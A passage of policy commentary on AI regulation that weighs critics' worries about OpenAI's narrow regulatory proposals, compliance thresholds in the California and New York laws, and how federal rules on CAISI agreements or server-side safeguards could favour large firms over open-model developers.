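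Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has almost the opposite worry. In *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, she points out that OpenAI qualifies its calls for regulation, for example by limiting them to artificial general intelligence or to models above a certain threshold. Rules limited in this way would not cover the products OpenAI already sells. On this view, companies support narrow laws to prevent broader ones, so a binding law can forestall a stricter one, as a voluntary pledge can.

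A law can't easily satisfy both sets of critics, because a threshold low enough to cover most existing products would also impose compliance costs on small firms. California and New York chose a high threshold, which spares small firms but leaves most existing products uncovered. Their laws could still hurt a start-up that grows quickly, but it could probably afford to comply by the time it reached the threshold.

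Federal rules could favour large firms in less obvious ways. If a law treated CAISI agreements as proof of compliance, as OpenAI once asked California to do, it would help the handful of companies that already have them. If it required safeguards that only work when a company runs the model on its own servers, it would hurt developers who let anyone download their models. Legislators could avoid the first problem by giving every developer above the threshold the same tests on the same terms. They could ease the second by judging each model on the harm it could do in the form its developer releases.
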